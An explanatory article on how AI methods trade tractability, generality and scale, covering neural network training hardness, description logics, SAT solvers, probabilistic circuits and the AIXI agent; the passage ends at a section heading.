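# Trade-offs between tractability, generality and scale in AI methods

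## What do tractability, generality and scale mean for an AI method?

Researchers compare methods in artificial intelligence by their tractability, generality and scale. Tractability is how well one can calculate or prove what a method does, generality is how widely it applies, and scale is how much it gains from more data and computing power. Few methods have all three. Those with a complete mathematical theory usually work only in narrow settings. The large neural networks behind current chatbots handle almost any task that fits into text and keep improving as they grow, but nobody can derive their behaviour from first principles.

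Generality is the range of tasks, data and assumptions over which a method works, or over which a result about the method holds. A theorem that covers only bell-shaped data has little generality, even if the method itself runs on data of any kind. Generality includes expressivity, the set of functions, distributions or statements that a model or language can represent. Scale is how large the model, data and computation can get while the method still runs and keeps improving. Some methods still run at large scale but stop improving. For example, a program that fits a straight line can easily process a billion data points, but the line hardly changes after the first few thousand.

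Tractability has two senses that are often confused. A problem is computationally tractable if the time a computer needs to solve it grows moderately with the problem's size. A method is analytically tractable if we can establish mathematically how it behaves, without running it. In physics, the motion of three bodies under gravity has no closed-form solution, meaning no finite formula that gives their positions at any date. *Where do you put a telescope?* (2023) uses it as an elementary example of a problem that lacks one. A computer can still calculate the motion in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) cites the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who defined simulation as a way of exploring models "where analytic methods are not available".

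### Models, losses and gradient descent

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, break a learning system into four parts: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output and contains adjustable numbers $\theta$, the parameters. People usually call the function together with its parameters a model. The task takes the form of a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the right answers in the data. The learning rule is some version of gradient descent: compute the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, then move each parameter a little way downhill,

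$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

In linear regression the model is a straight line. Take a line through the origin, $f(x) = wx$, and two data points, (1, 1) and (2, 3). The squared errors add up to $L(w) = (1-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 = 5w^2 - 14w + 10$, a parabola with its lowest point at $w = 1.4$. The formula $w = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$ gives this best slope directly, without a search, and a matrix version covers any number of inputs. We can also work out the course of training algebraically. With a learning rate of 0.05, gradient descent halves the distance to 1.4 at every step, whatever the starting point.

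A neural network replaces the line with many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Common choices are tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons form layers, and those between input and output are called hidden neurons. The non-linear function is essential because, as Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) point out in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training*, a fully connected network of purely linear neurons amounts to linear regression under squared error.

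Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). In a transformer's attention layers, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. The layer multiplies one token's query with the other tokens' keys, turns the products into positive weights that add up to one, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by these numbers. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. According to Simon and colleagues, modern systems have hundreds of billions of parameters and are trained on trillions of tokens.

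### A network with two parameters

Even a single neuron is harder to fit than a linear regression. Let $f(x) = a\tanh(wx)$, with parameters $a$ and $w$. Since $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, the settings $(a, w)$ and $(-a, -w)$ give the same function and therefore the same loss. Their midpoint is $(0, 0)$, where the function is zero for every input. Suppose the data is a single point, $x = 1$ with $y = 2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. The settings $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$ both fit it perfectly, with a loss of 0, but the loss at their midpoint is $y^2 \approx 2.32$.

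A convex function's value halfway between two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points. In the example, the loss averages 0 at the two points but is 2.32 halfway between them, so it is not convex. The same argument works for any data that some setting of $a$ and $w$ fits better than the zero function does.

Much of classical optimisation theory depends on convexity. If a smooth convex loss has a minimum, every local minimum is also global, and gradient descent with small enough steps gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss. The tanh neuron's loss is not convex, so those theorems don't apply. Gradient descent that starts at the origin, where $a$ and $w$ are both zero, never moves, because the slope there is zero in every direction. Yet the origin is not a minimum, since the loss falls if $a$ and $w$ move slightly away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move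 with opposite signs.

Losing the guarantee does little harm in this case. The slope is zero only at the origin and at perfect fits, and gradient descent with small steps reaches a perfect fit from almost any start. With two parameters and one data point, a student can check this by hand. Larger networks have far more of these duplicate settings, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues for the common architectures. Swapping two neurons in a layer along with their weights leaves the function unchanged, as does the sign flip of tanh. A hidden layer of ten tanh neurons therefore has, in general, $2^{10} \times 10!$ settings for the same function, or about 3.7 billion. In deeper networks, the factorials for each layer multiply together, as *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) shows.

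The loss can be high between two settings of a network's weights that compute the same function. In one experiment, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) trained a network to a minimum of the loss, then multiplied one layer's weights by a factor and divided the next layer's weights by the same factor. The function stayed the same, but the loss halfway between the old and new weights grew without limit as the factor increased.

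### Polynomial time, exponential time and NP-hardness

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best parameters. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the running time of the best possible algorithm, gives reasons to doubt that any other algorithm can always find them efficiently.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size $n$, such as $n^3$, and in exponential time if it grows like $2^n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps per second. At the same speed, $2^{100}$ steps take about 40 trillion years. These counts usually describe the worst case, which is the most steps needed for any input of a given size. The average case describes typical inputs, so it depends on an assumption about which inputs are typical.

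A problem is generally considered feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists several caveats. By this standard, an algorithm that takes $n^{1000}$ steps is feasible even though it is useless in practice, and one that takes $2^{0.000001n}$ steps is infeasible even though it would run quickly on inputs of ordinary size. Practical feasibility is also a problem in statistical research, where *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports a shortage of algorithms that both reach the best possible statistical accuracy and can be run in practice.

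NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula is an AND of many clauses, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Checking one assignment is easy, but a formula with $n$ variables has $2^n$ possible assignments. Most theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT exists, but nobody has proved it.

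Hardness assumptions can turn out to be false. Many results rested on the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The new running times still grow faster than every polynomial, so they don't change what NP-hardness means. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, says that OpenAI's algorithm gives no new results for other NP problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

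*The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that finding the best parameters for a ReLU network is NP-hard, even for a single neuron. The proof starts from set cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some $k$ sets from a given family together contain every item on a list. It assigns a weight to each set and encodes the rules of the problem in the training data, so an algorithm that always found the best fit would also solve every set cover problem. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) shows that training two-layer networks stays NP-hard when the inputs have only two dimensions. But Brand and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks of constant size in which every hidden neuron feeds at most one other neuron.

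These hardness results concern finding exact optima in the worst case, whereas practitioners want a good fit on data that was not designed to be difficult. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists Gaussian inputs and other average-case assumptions among the conditions that can change whether a problem is hard. 3-SAT is hard in the worst case, yet solvers handle many formulas of practical interest quickly. According to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), practitioners typically choose a popular optimiser such as Adam because it is fast, and pay little attention to its convergence guarantees.

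### Running a network and proving something about it

Once trained, a plain feedforward network needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight to compute an output, so the time grows in proportion to the network's size. Even a network with a hundred billion parameters is therefore tractable in the computational sense.

A proof about the network has to cover all inputs. Suppose a network reads pictures of 100 black or white pixels, and an engineer wants to know whether any picture makes it output "stop". There are $2^{100}$ pictures, so checking them one by one would take trillions of years, even at a tiny fraction of a second each. A proof has to use the structure of the network instead. Some questions about structure are also hard. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons for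 such a network is NP-hard, even when the input is a single number.

A method can also be tractable to analyze but intractable to run. Brute-force search for 3-SAT is impractically slow on large formulas, but it is easy to show that it always gives the right answer and needs at most $2^n$ trials for $n$ variables, because it tries every assignment.

Simon and colleagues argue that neural networks are hard to analyse mainly because they are complex. Researchers know the training equation exactly and can record every weight and gradient, but the parts interact non-linearly and in enormous numbers, and nobody has yet found a simple description of natural data. Simon and colleagues put their hopes in average-case predictions, which are calculated values for typical behaviour that an experiment can confirm or refute. A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement about every input or problem in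 a class. Both count as analysis, but an accurate prediction for typical inputs doesn't rule out a rare input on which the network fails badly.

### What three familiar methods lack

Linear regression is fast, has a complete theory and runs on enormous data sets. It lacks generality because it can only fit a straight line, and more data only makes the estimate of that line more precise. AIXI, an idealised agent, has a compact definition and covers every computable environment, but it lacks scale because no computer can calculate its choices. A large language model has both generality and scale. The same training method produces a system that translates, writes programs and proves theorems, and larger versions do these things better. But it lacks tractability, since its developers mostly have to run a new model to find out how well it will do on a task.

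### Hardness results and experience

The evidence for a trade-off between tractability, generality and scale comes from hardness results for particular problems and from researchers' experience so far. No theorem shows that a method can't have all three.

The essay *The Capability-Tractability Tradeoff* gives a simple reason why more general systems tend to be harder to analyze. The more things a system can represent, the fewer features they all share, and the more likely a claim about all of them is to have a counterexample. We can determine exactly which inputs a finite automaton accepts, because it is a very limited kind of machine. Turing machines can carry out any computation, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether one will ever stop. Similarly, more expressive logical languages tend to be harder to analyze.

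But results of this type apply to whole classes. The halting theorem does not prevent programmers from proving that a particular program stops, which they do routinely. A trained network is also one member of a huge class, and it may have structure that most members lack. The essay itself acknowledges that new techniques sometimes make a system more capable without making it less tractable, or more tractable without making it less capable.

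The best-known argument from experience is by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit growing computing power prove most effective in the end. His examples include chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most researchers in the field had relied on human knowledge of the game, and speech recognition, where statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and the vocal tract. These cases are good evidence that generality and scale go together, but weaker evidence that the two must make methods harder to analyse. Sutton contrasts general methods with built-in human knowledge, and search, one of the two techniques he recommends, has a simple mathematical description. He also grants that building in human knowledge and exploiting computing power need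 not conflict in principle, though they compete for researchers' time.

The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* reports that over the past decade, carefully designed and mathematically principled architectures brought only marginal improvements, while engineering efforts with ever more data and parameters led to capabilities that existing theory had not predicted. This is a fair description of where progress came from, but it doesn't show whether combining tractability, generality and scale is impossible or whether too few people have worked on it.

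## Why does exact reasoning get harder as a model can express more?

In the early 1980s many AI programs stored knowledge in frames, structured descriptions of concepts such as "a person with at least one child, all of whose sons are lawyers". One of the main tasks was to work out which descriptions were more general than others. A description subsumes another if everything that fits the second must, by definition, also fit the first. For example, "person with at least two children" subsumes "person with at least three sons". Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, found that subsumption was easy to compute in a simple frame language, but that adding a single construct to the language made it a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

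### From frames to description logics

Their smaller language builds descriptions from named concepts with three operators. AND requires several concepts at once, SOME requires at least one thing to fill a role such as "child", and ALL requires everything that fills a role to fit a concept. For example, (AND person (SOME child) (ALL child doctor)) describes a parent whose children are all doctors. To test whether description $a$ subsumes description $b$, the algorithm first removes nested ANDs and combines all conditions on the same role into one ALL. It then checks that each part of $a$ has a match in $b$, comparing the contents of ALLs recursively. This takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for descriptions of length $n$.

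The full language adds RESTR, which narrows a role, so that (RESTR child male) means "son". Although the language still has no "or" and no "not", RESTR makes it possible to write descriptions that require reasoning by cases. Suppose all of a person's friends who have a child who is a doctor are rich, and all of the person's friends whose doctor children are all lawyers are rich. Then all the friends are rich. A friend with a doctor child is rich by the first condition. A friend without one is rich by the second, because "all doctor children are lawyers" is trivially true of somebody who has no doctor children. Neither condition alone implies the conclusion, so an algorithm that compares descriptions part by part misses it.

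With $n$ such distinctions there can be $2^n$ combinations to consider. Brachman and Levesque used descriptions of this kind to encode implications between propositional formulas, which proved that subsumption in the full language is co-NP-complete. Subsumption is therefore as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and a polynomial-time algorithm for subsumption would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

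They called the jump a "computational cliff", but not every addition to the language causes one. Subsumption stayed tractable when they added both an operator for "at least $n$ fillers" and one that chains roles together, which make it possible to describe a person with at least two grandchildren.

Languages of this type developed into description logics, and according to *Frame-Based Systems*, researchers have analysed the complexity of subsumption for many variants since the 1984 paper. One of the weakest variants, EL, is also one of the most useful. It has AND and can express "has some filler of this kind", as in a disease whose location is some part of the heart, but it lacks ALL, "or" and "not". In Brachman and Levesque's notation, "some filler of this kind" combines SOME with RESTR, so EL keeps RESTR, the construct that caused the trouble, and drops ALL instead. Without ALL, no description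 is true merely because counterexamples are missing, so the argument about the rich friends does not apply, and subsumption takes polynomial time. SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of more than 350,000 clinical concepts that hospitals use for patient records, stays largely within EL, and specialised programs can compute its whole hierarchy in less than a minute. Because EL lacks "not", SNOMED CT can define a concept by what is absent, such as pneumonia without fever, only by introducing the absence as a separate concept.

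### Databases, Horn clauses and general logic

Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, gave a general reason for this difficulty. In their view, the expressive power of logic matters in AI mostly because it lets us leave things unsaid. A database of university courses lists every course with its department, so a program can find the number of computer science courses by counting rows. Suppose the list has two, csc248 and csc373, and we also learn that csc148 or csc149 or both belong to computer science, but that csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. Then there must be three, but no row records the third, and a program has to rule out csc149 to find it.

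Horn clauses can express more than a database but less than general logic. In their simplest form they are facts, such as "the pump is on", and rules of the form "if $p_1$ and $p_2$ and … and $p_m$, then $q$". To find everything that follows, a program starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions it has established, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats. It needs to apply each rule at most once, so with suitable bookkeeping the time grows in proportion to the total length of the rules.

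General propositional logic, unlike Horn clauses, can express that the fault is in the pump or the valve without specifying which, but a program may then have to try both possibilities. Twenty independent statements of this kind give about a million combinations, and deciding what follows from a set of general propositional formulas is co-NP-complete. Other features can make reasoning hard even with Horn clauses. Levesque and Brachman point out that with variables and function symbols, as in the programming language Prolog, it is undecidable in general whether a fact follows from a set of Horn clauses. Functions can generate infinitely many objects.

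### Why SAT solvers work anyway

Engineers routinely use programs for propositional satisfiability (SAT) to check chip designs and software, even though these results suggest that such programs should be useless on large problems. The formulas can have millions of variables and clauses.

A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows. If all but one of the terms in a clause are false, the last one must be true, which may force further values. This is much like chaining Horn clauses and just as fast. When the forced values contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it, adds a new clause that forbids this combination, and returns to an earlier guess. A learned clause with only two terms excludes a quarter of all assignments.

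NP-hardness is compatible with this success because it concerns only the worst case. It leaves open how common the hard formulas are and whether anybody needs to solve them. Formulas from a chip design reflect the design's structure, in which most components interact with only a few others.

Even some small formulas are hard. One family of formulas states that $n+1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with no two in the same hole. For 20 holes, the formula has 420 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. We can see at once that it has no solution, but standard solvers work only by combining clauses, and the length of the shortest such proof grows exponentially with $n$. This is a proven limit of the method, and it holds whether or not P equals NP.

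SAT solvers are therefore tractable on many real problems, but no mathematical theory reliably predicts from an industrial formula whether a solver will need a second or a year. Levesque and Brachman considered this unpredictability unacceptable in a general-purpose reasoning component. They wrote that a mathematician with an open problem can wait months for a theorem prover, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining cannot. They also rejected a time limit after which the program answers "unknown", because the answers would then depend on the details of the program as well as on what the knowledge implies. The later success of solvers shows that their standard was too strict for engineering in general, but their objection still applies where a late answer is worthless.

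### What the refuted hypotheses supported

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was an attempt to say more precisely how hard the worst case is. OpenAI's refutation of October 2026 is an algorithm that decides formulas with $n$ variables and clauses of any fixed length in roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. The exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of $n$, which contradicts the hypothesis. It also contradicts the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which held that as the permitted clauses get longer, the time needed comes arbitrarily close to $2^n$. An internal model at Anthropic found the core of that company's own algorithm without human input, in 14 million tokens of output. By the end of November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes.

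None of this makes solvers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's parameters that the version with the best bound only does exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

The refutation matters more for theory, because researchers had derived many finer lower bounds from the two hypotheses. Computational Complexity gives several examples. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Finding a clique of $k$ points among $n$ by trying every group takes about $n^k$ steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do essentially better. SETH implied that finding two orthogonal vectors among $n$ takes about $n^2$ steps, as many as comparing every pair, if the vectors have enough entries. Lower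 bounds for the attention layers of transformers lose their support in the same way. All these bounds may still be true, but a proof that starts from a false assumption gives no reason to believe them.

Brachman and Levesque's result and the hardness results for training neural networks don't depend on either hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) explains why the assumption that P differs from NP always had better support than ETH. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that SAT is NP-hard, which ties the assumption to every problem in NP. ETH had no comparable theorem, and its main support was that many people had failed to find a faster algorithm. The post suggests a weaker replacement: for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting that.

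### How a probabilistic circuit computes exact answers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms also count how many assignments satisfy a formula. Such counting is a special case of probabilistic reasoning. If a fair coin sets each of the $n$ variables, the probability that the formula is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$. A model that can represent arbitrary formulas and compute every probability exactly would therefore have to solve SAT. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, notes that inference is NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models. Ordinary neural networks avoid the problem because they learn to answer only one or a few kinds of question. A classifier that predicts a label from some features can't in general predict half of the features from the other half.

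Probabilistic circuits restrict the model so that many such questions stay easy. A circuit is a network with three kinds of node. Each input node holds a distribution over one variable. A product node multiplies its inputs, which treats them as independent. A sum node represents a mixture by taking a weighted average of its inputs, with fixed, nonnegative weights that sum to one.

Take two yes-or-no variables, A and B, and a mixture of two components with weights 0.6 and 0.4. In the first component A has probability 0.9 and B has 0.2. In the second, A has 0.1 and B has 0.7. The circuit has four input nodes, two product nodes and one sum node at the top:

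$$p(a,b) = 0.6\,p_1(a)\,p_1(b) + 0.4\,p_2(a)\,p_2(b).$$

The probability of A alone is the sum of $p(a,b)$ over both values of $b$. Since $p_1(a)$ does not depend on $b$, we can move the sum inward to $p_1(b)$, whose values add up to 1. The same happens in the second component. We can therefore compute the probability by setting both input nodes for B to 1 and evaluating the circuit once from bottom to top.

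| Probability of | First product | Second product | Sum node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.136 |
| A | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.58 |
| B | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.40 |

The probability of B given A is 0.136 / 0.58, or about 0.23, compared with 0.40 without knowing A. A and B are independent within each component, but the mixture makes them dependent because observing A makes the first component more likely, and B is rare in that component. With 100 yes-or-no variables, finding the probability of one of them by brute force means adding $2^{99}$ terms, while a circuit needs only one pass, which takes time proportional to its size.

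The shortcut works because of two structural rules. Decomposability requires the inputs of a product node to depend on different variables. If two inputs shared the variable B and each equalled 0.5 for both values of B, the correct sum would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, but moving the addition inward would give 1 × 1 = 1. Smoothness requires all inputs of a sum node to cover the same variables. Some questions require more structure. To find the most probable complete assignment efficiently, a circuit should also be deterministic, meaning that for any complete assignment, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero.

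Exact integration also depends on the sum nodes having fixed weights. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) instead makes the active branch of a sum node depend on the input, by dividing the input space into regions around learned centre points. The boundaries of these regions are usually slanted. In a region such as $a + b < 1$, the possible values of $b$ depend on $a$, so the integral over the region no longer splits into one factor for each variable. In general, computing this integral is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula.

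They propose two workarounds. The first uses a smaller box inside each region and a larger box around it, both with sides parallel to the axes, to give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the exact answer. The second allows only regions that split the same way as the circuit's product nodes, which makes exact answers possible again but limits the shapes the regions can take.

### Why circuits trail transformers in language modelling

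Probabilistic circuits have been useful for lossless compression and for steering the output of language models, but they predict text less well than transformers. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace this gap to two consequences of the structure that makes circuits tractable.

One limit comes from how a circuit forms its prediction. Hidden Markov models, for example, are simple circuits in which an unobserved state changes from token to token and each state has its own distribution over the next token. The prediction is an average of these distributions, which is a severe limit for a model with 128 states and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each distribution can give more than half of its probability to only one token, and an average never exceeds the largest of the values being averaged. So at most 128 tokens can receive a probability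 above 50%, although in real text the context often nearly determines the next word.

A transformer instead computes a score, or logit, for each token and applies softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. If one token's score exceeds the others by enough, its probability gets as close to 1 as needed. Even with a two-dimensional internal representation, the tokens can be arranged around a circle so that each gets the highest score in some direction.

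To isolate this effect, Zhao and colleagues built two hybrids. One gives the hidden Markov model a softmax output, and the other makes a two-layer transformer average fixed distributions as a circuit does. They trained the hybrids and the two original models on three datasets: a list of English words, where the task was to guess the last letter; about 20,000 sequences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text; and 200,000 sequences from Wikipedia. Both types of model did better with softmax than with averaging on all three. On the Penn Treebank, the hidden Markov model with softmax came close to the transformer. On Wikipedia, it beat the averaging transformer but still did worse than the ordinary one.

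The comparison between the transformers is fairer, because at the largest size both have 13.27 million parameters. The hidden Markov model grows from 6.45 to 12.93 million parameters with the new output, so part of its improvement may come from size. After the change, the one-pass method for marginals no longer works for the model as a whole, because softmax is not a sum or product node.

The other consequence is that routing is fixed. In a transformer, attention determines for each input which tokens exchange information. Most large circuits instead use a single tree, chosen in advance, to set which groups of variables meet at each product node. Zhao and colleagues tested this with sequences built from random tokens. In one data set each token is followed by a copy, and in the other the second half of the sequence repeats the first. They trained one circuit whose tree pairs neighbouring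 positions and another whose tree pairs each position in the first half with the matching position in the second. The table gives the average loss per token, where lower is better.

| Data | Tree for neighbours | Tree for distant pairs | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

In the experiment, a circuit with the right tree nearly matches the transformer, but its loss doubles if the tree is wrong. According to a theorem in the paper, circuits can connect two groups of variables as strongly as transformers can if the division between the groups fits the tree. But the proof mainly gives an upper limit for circuits, and shows that they reach it only when the division separates a single branch from the rest, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem.

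It is less clear how much fixed routing matters for real language. Zhao and colleagues also trained transformers whose attention had to follow a fixed tree. On the Penn Treebank, these transformers had losses of 3.827 and 3.871, slightly worse than the 3.818 of an ordinary transformer. On a mixture of the two copying tasks, they scored 3.312 and 3.154 against 3.077, but the 3.312 result varied by 0.461 between runs, which is more than its gap from the ordinary transformer.

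A circuit can also combine several trees and still compute exact marginals, since decomposability does not require all product nodes to follow the same tree. Zhao and colleagues prove that such circuits are strictly more expressive. For example, two distributions may each have a small circuit even though no single tree suits both. A circuit that uses an extra variable to switch between them stays small if each half keeps its own tree, whereas any single-tree circuit for the combined distribution must be very large. However, multiplying two circuits takes polynomial time only when they share a tree, and is in general as hard as counting satisfying assignments when their trees differ.

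In practice, the freedom to combine circuits with different trees has helped little so far. Combining them lowered the loss from 6.219 to 5.431 on the mixed copying tasks and from 6.975 to 6.779 on sentences from air travel enquiries, but the loss stayed at 6.527 on the Penn Treebank.

Larger circuits have a similar problem. Shao and Liu (2026), in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits*, trained circuits on small image patches and measured the mutual information between groups of pixels, which is how many bits one group reveals about the other. A mixture with $h$ components can carry at most $\log_2 h$ bits between two groups. In the example with A and B, the limit is 1 bit and the two variables share about 0.12. Each doubling of $h$ raises the limit by one bit, but between 16 and 2,048 components the trained circuits gained only 0.23 bits per doubling on average. The largest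 reached 3.62 bits out of a possible 11, while Shao and Liu estimated that the image data contained at least 8.37. The circuits could have represented much more of the dependence between pixels than they learned in training.

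## Why do ideal agents and provable reinforcement learning stay small?

Probabilistic circuits give exact answers because they restrict what a model can represent. AIXI, the idealised agent that Hutter (2003) set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has almost no such restriction. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could produce its observations.

### How AIXI chooses an action

An agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent performs an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r$, which is a number. AIXI keeps every program whose output matches the observations and rewards so far, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward up to $m$ cycles ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo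 AIXI Approximation*, write the whole agent in one line, which in simplified notation reads

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\,\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m} R\,W, \qquad W = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

Here $a_1$ is the next action, $a_2$ the one after it and so on, and $e_i$ is the observation and reward that follow $a_i$. $R$ is the total reward in a particular future, and $W$ is the sum of the weights of all programs $q$ that match the past and would produce that future. The maxima and sums alternate because AIXI plans to choose the best action at each later step too, given what it has observed by then.

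Suppose only two programs fit the past, with lengths of 10 and 13 bits, and one action remains. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the short program gives a reward of 1 for going left and the long one gives 5 for going right, the expected rewards are 8/9 and 5/9, and AIXI goes left. If the long program gave 10 instead, AIXI would go right, even though that program is less likely, because 10/9 is more than 8/9.

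### What theorems say about AIXI

If the true environment is computable and its shortest description has $K$ bits, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predicted probabilities add up to at most $K \ln 2$ over an unlimited future. For a 1,000-bit environment this limit is about 693, so serious errors must eventually become rare.

The guarantees for AIXI's actions are much weaker than those for its predictions. One measure of intelligence averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes, but the weights depend on the choice of programming language. For pure prediction, changing the language adds only a constant to the number of errors. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that it can completely change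 how AIXI acts.

Their construction combines an arbitrary computable rule of behaviour with a language that gives high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the rule leads to zero reward forever. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and this hypothesis has probability 10/11, departing from the rule is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore obeys the rule as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. Because it always obeys, it never tests the hypothesis and never sees evidence against it. The prediction guarantee still holds, because it covers only the results of actions that AIXI takes.

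Leike and Hutter also examined Pareto optimality, which Hutter had proved for AIXI. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property is no reason to prefer AIXI to other agents.

More exploration helps. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) constructed AIQI, an agent that predicts its future reward for each action without modelling the environment and sometimes acts at random. They proved that its expected future reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. AIXI can't match this, because an earlier theorem rules out margins below 1/4 for every deterministic agent. The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct account of the rewards its own behaviour will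 bring, even though that behaviour depends on the hypotheses. Theorists can satisfy this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI with such an oracle still assumes unlimited computation.

### From AIXI to a program that plays Pac-Man

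No computer can run AIXI, because some programs never produce their next output and no algorithm can identify all of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also proves that no program can keep revising its answer and always settle on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which a finite calculation can't always establish. A program that revises its answer can always settle on an action whose value is within a small margin of the best, but we never know whether it has run long enough.

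Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. He argued that it outperforms every other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is more than $10^{30}$.

Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation by replacing both computationally demanding parts. Their agent averages over prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. These trees predict the next bit from the most recent ones, up to 96 in their experiments. Context tree weighting computes this average exactly, in time proportional to the depth of the trees. The agent also samples a few hundred or thousand possible futures instead of examining every one, and concentrates on those that look promising.

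The agent came close to optimal play in eight small test problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses against a random opponent, and a poker game with three cards. A simple maze took 2,500 cycles of experience and half a second of search per move, while the poker game took five million cycles. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings and things in its line of sight. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

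Veness and colleagues thought their agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, because a short suffix tree can't predict them well. The agent also needed random moves to explore, because the full Bayesian calculation of when exploration is worthwhile took too much computation. The approximation was faster because it gave up most of AIXI's generality, and even its $10^{60}$ states were manageable only because short contexts were enough to play reasonably well.

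### Regret and the number of states

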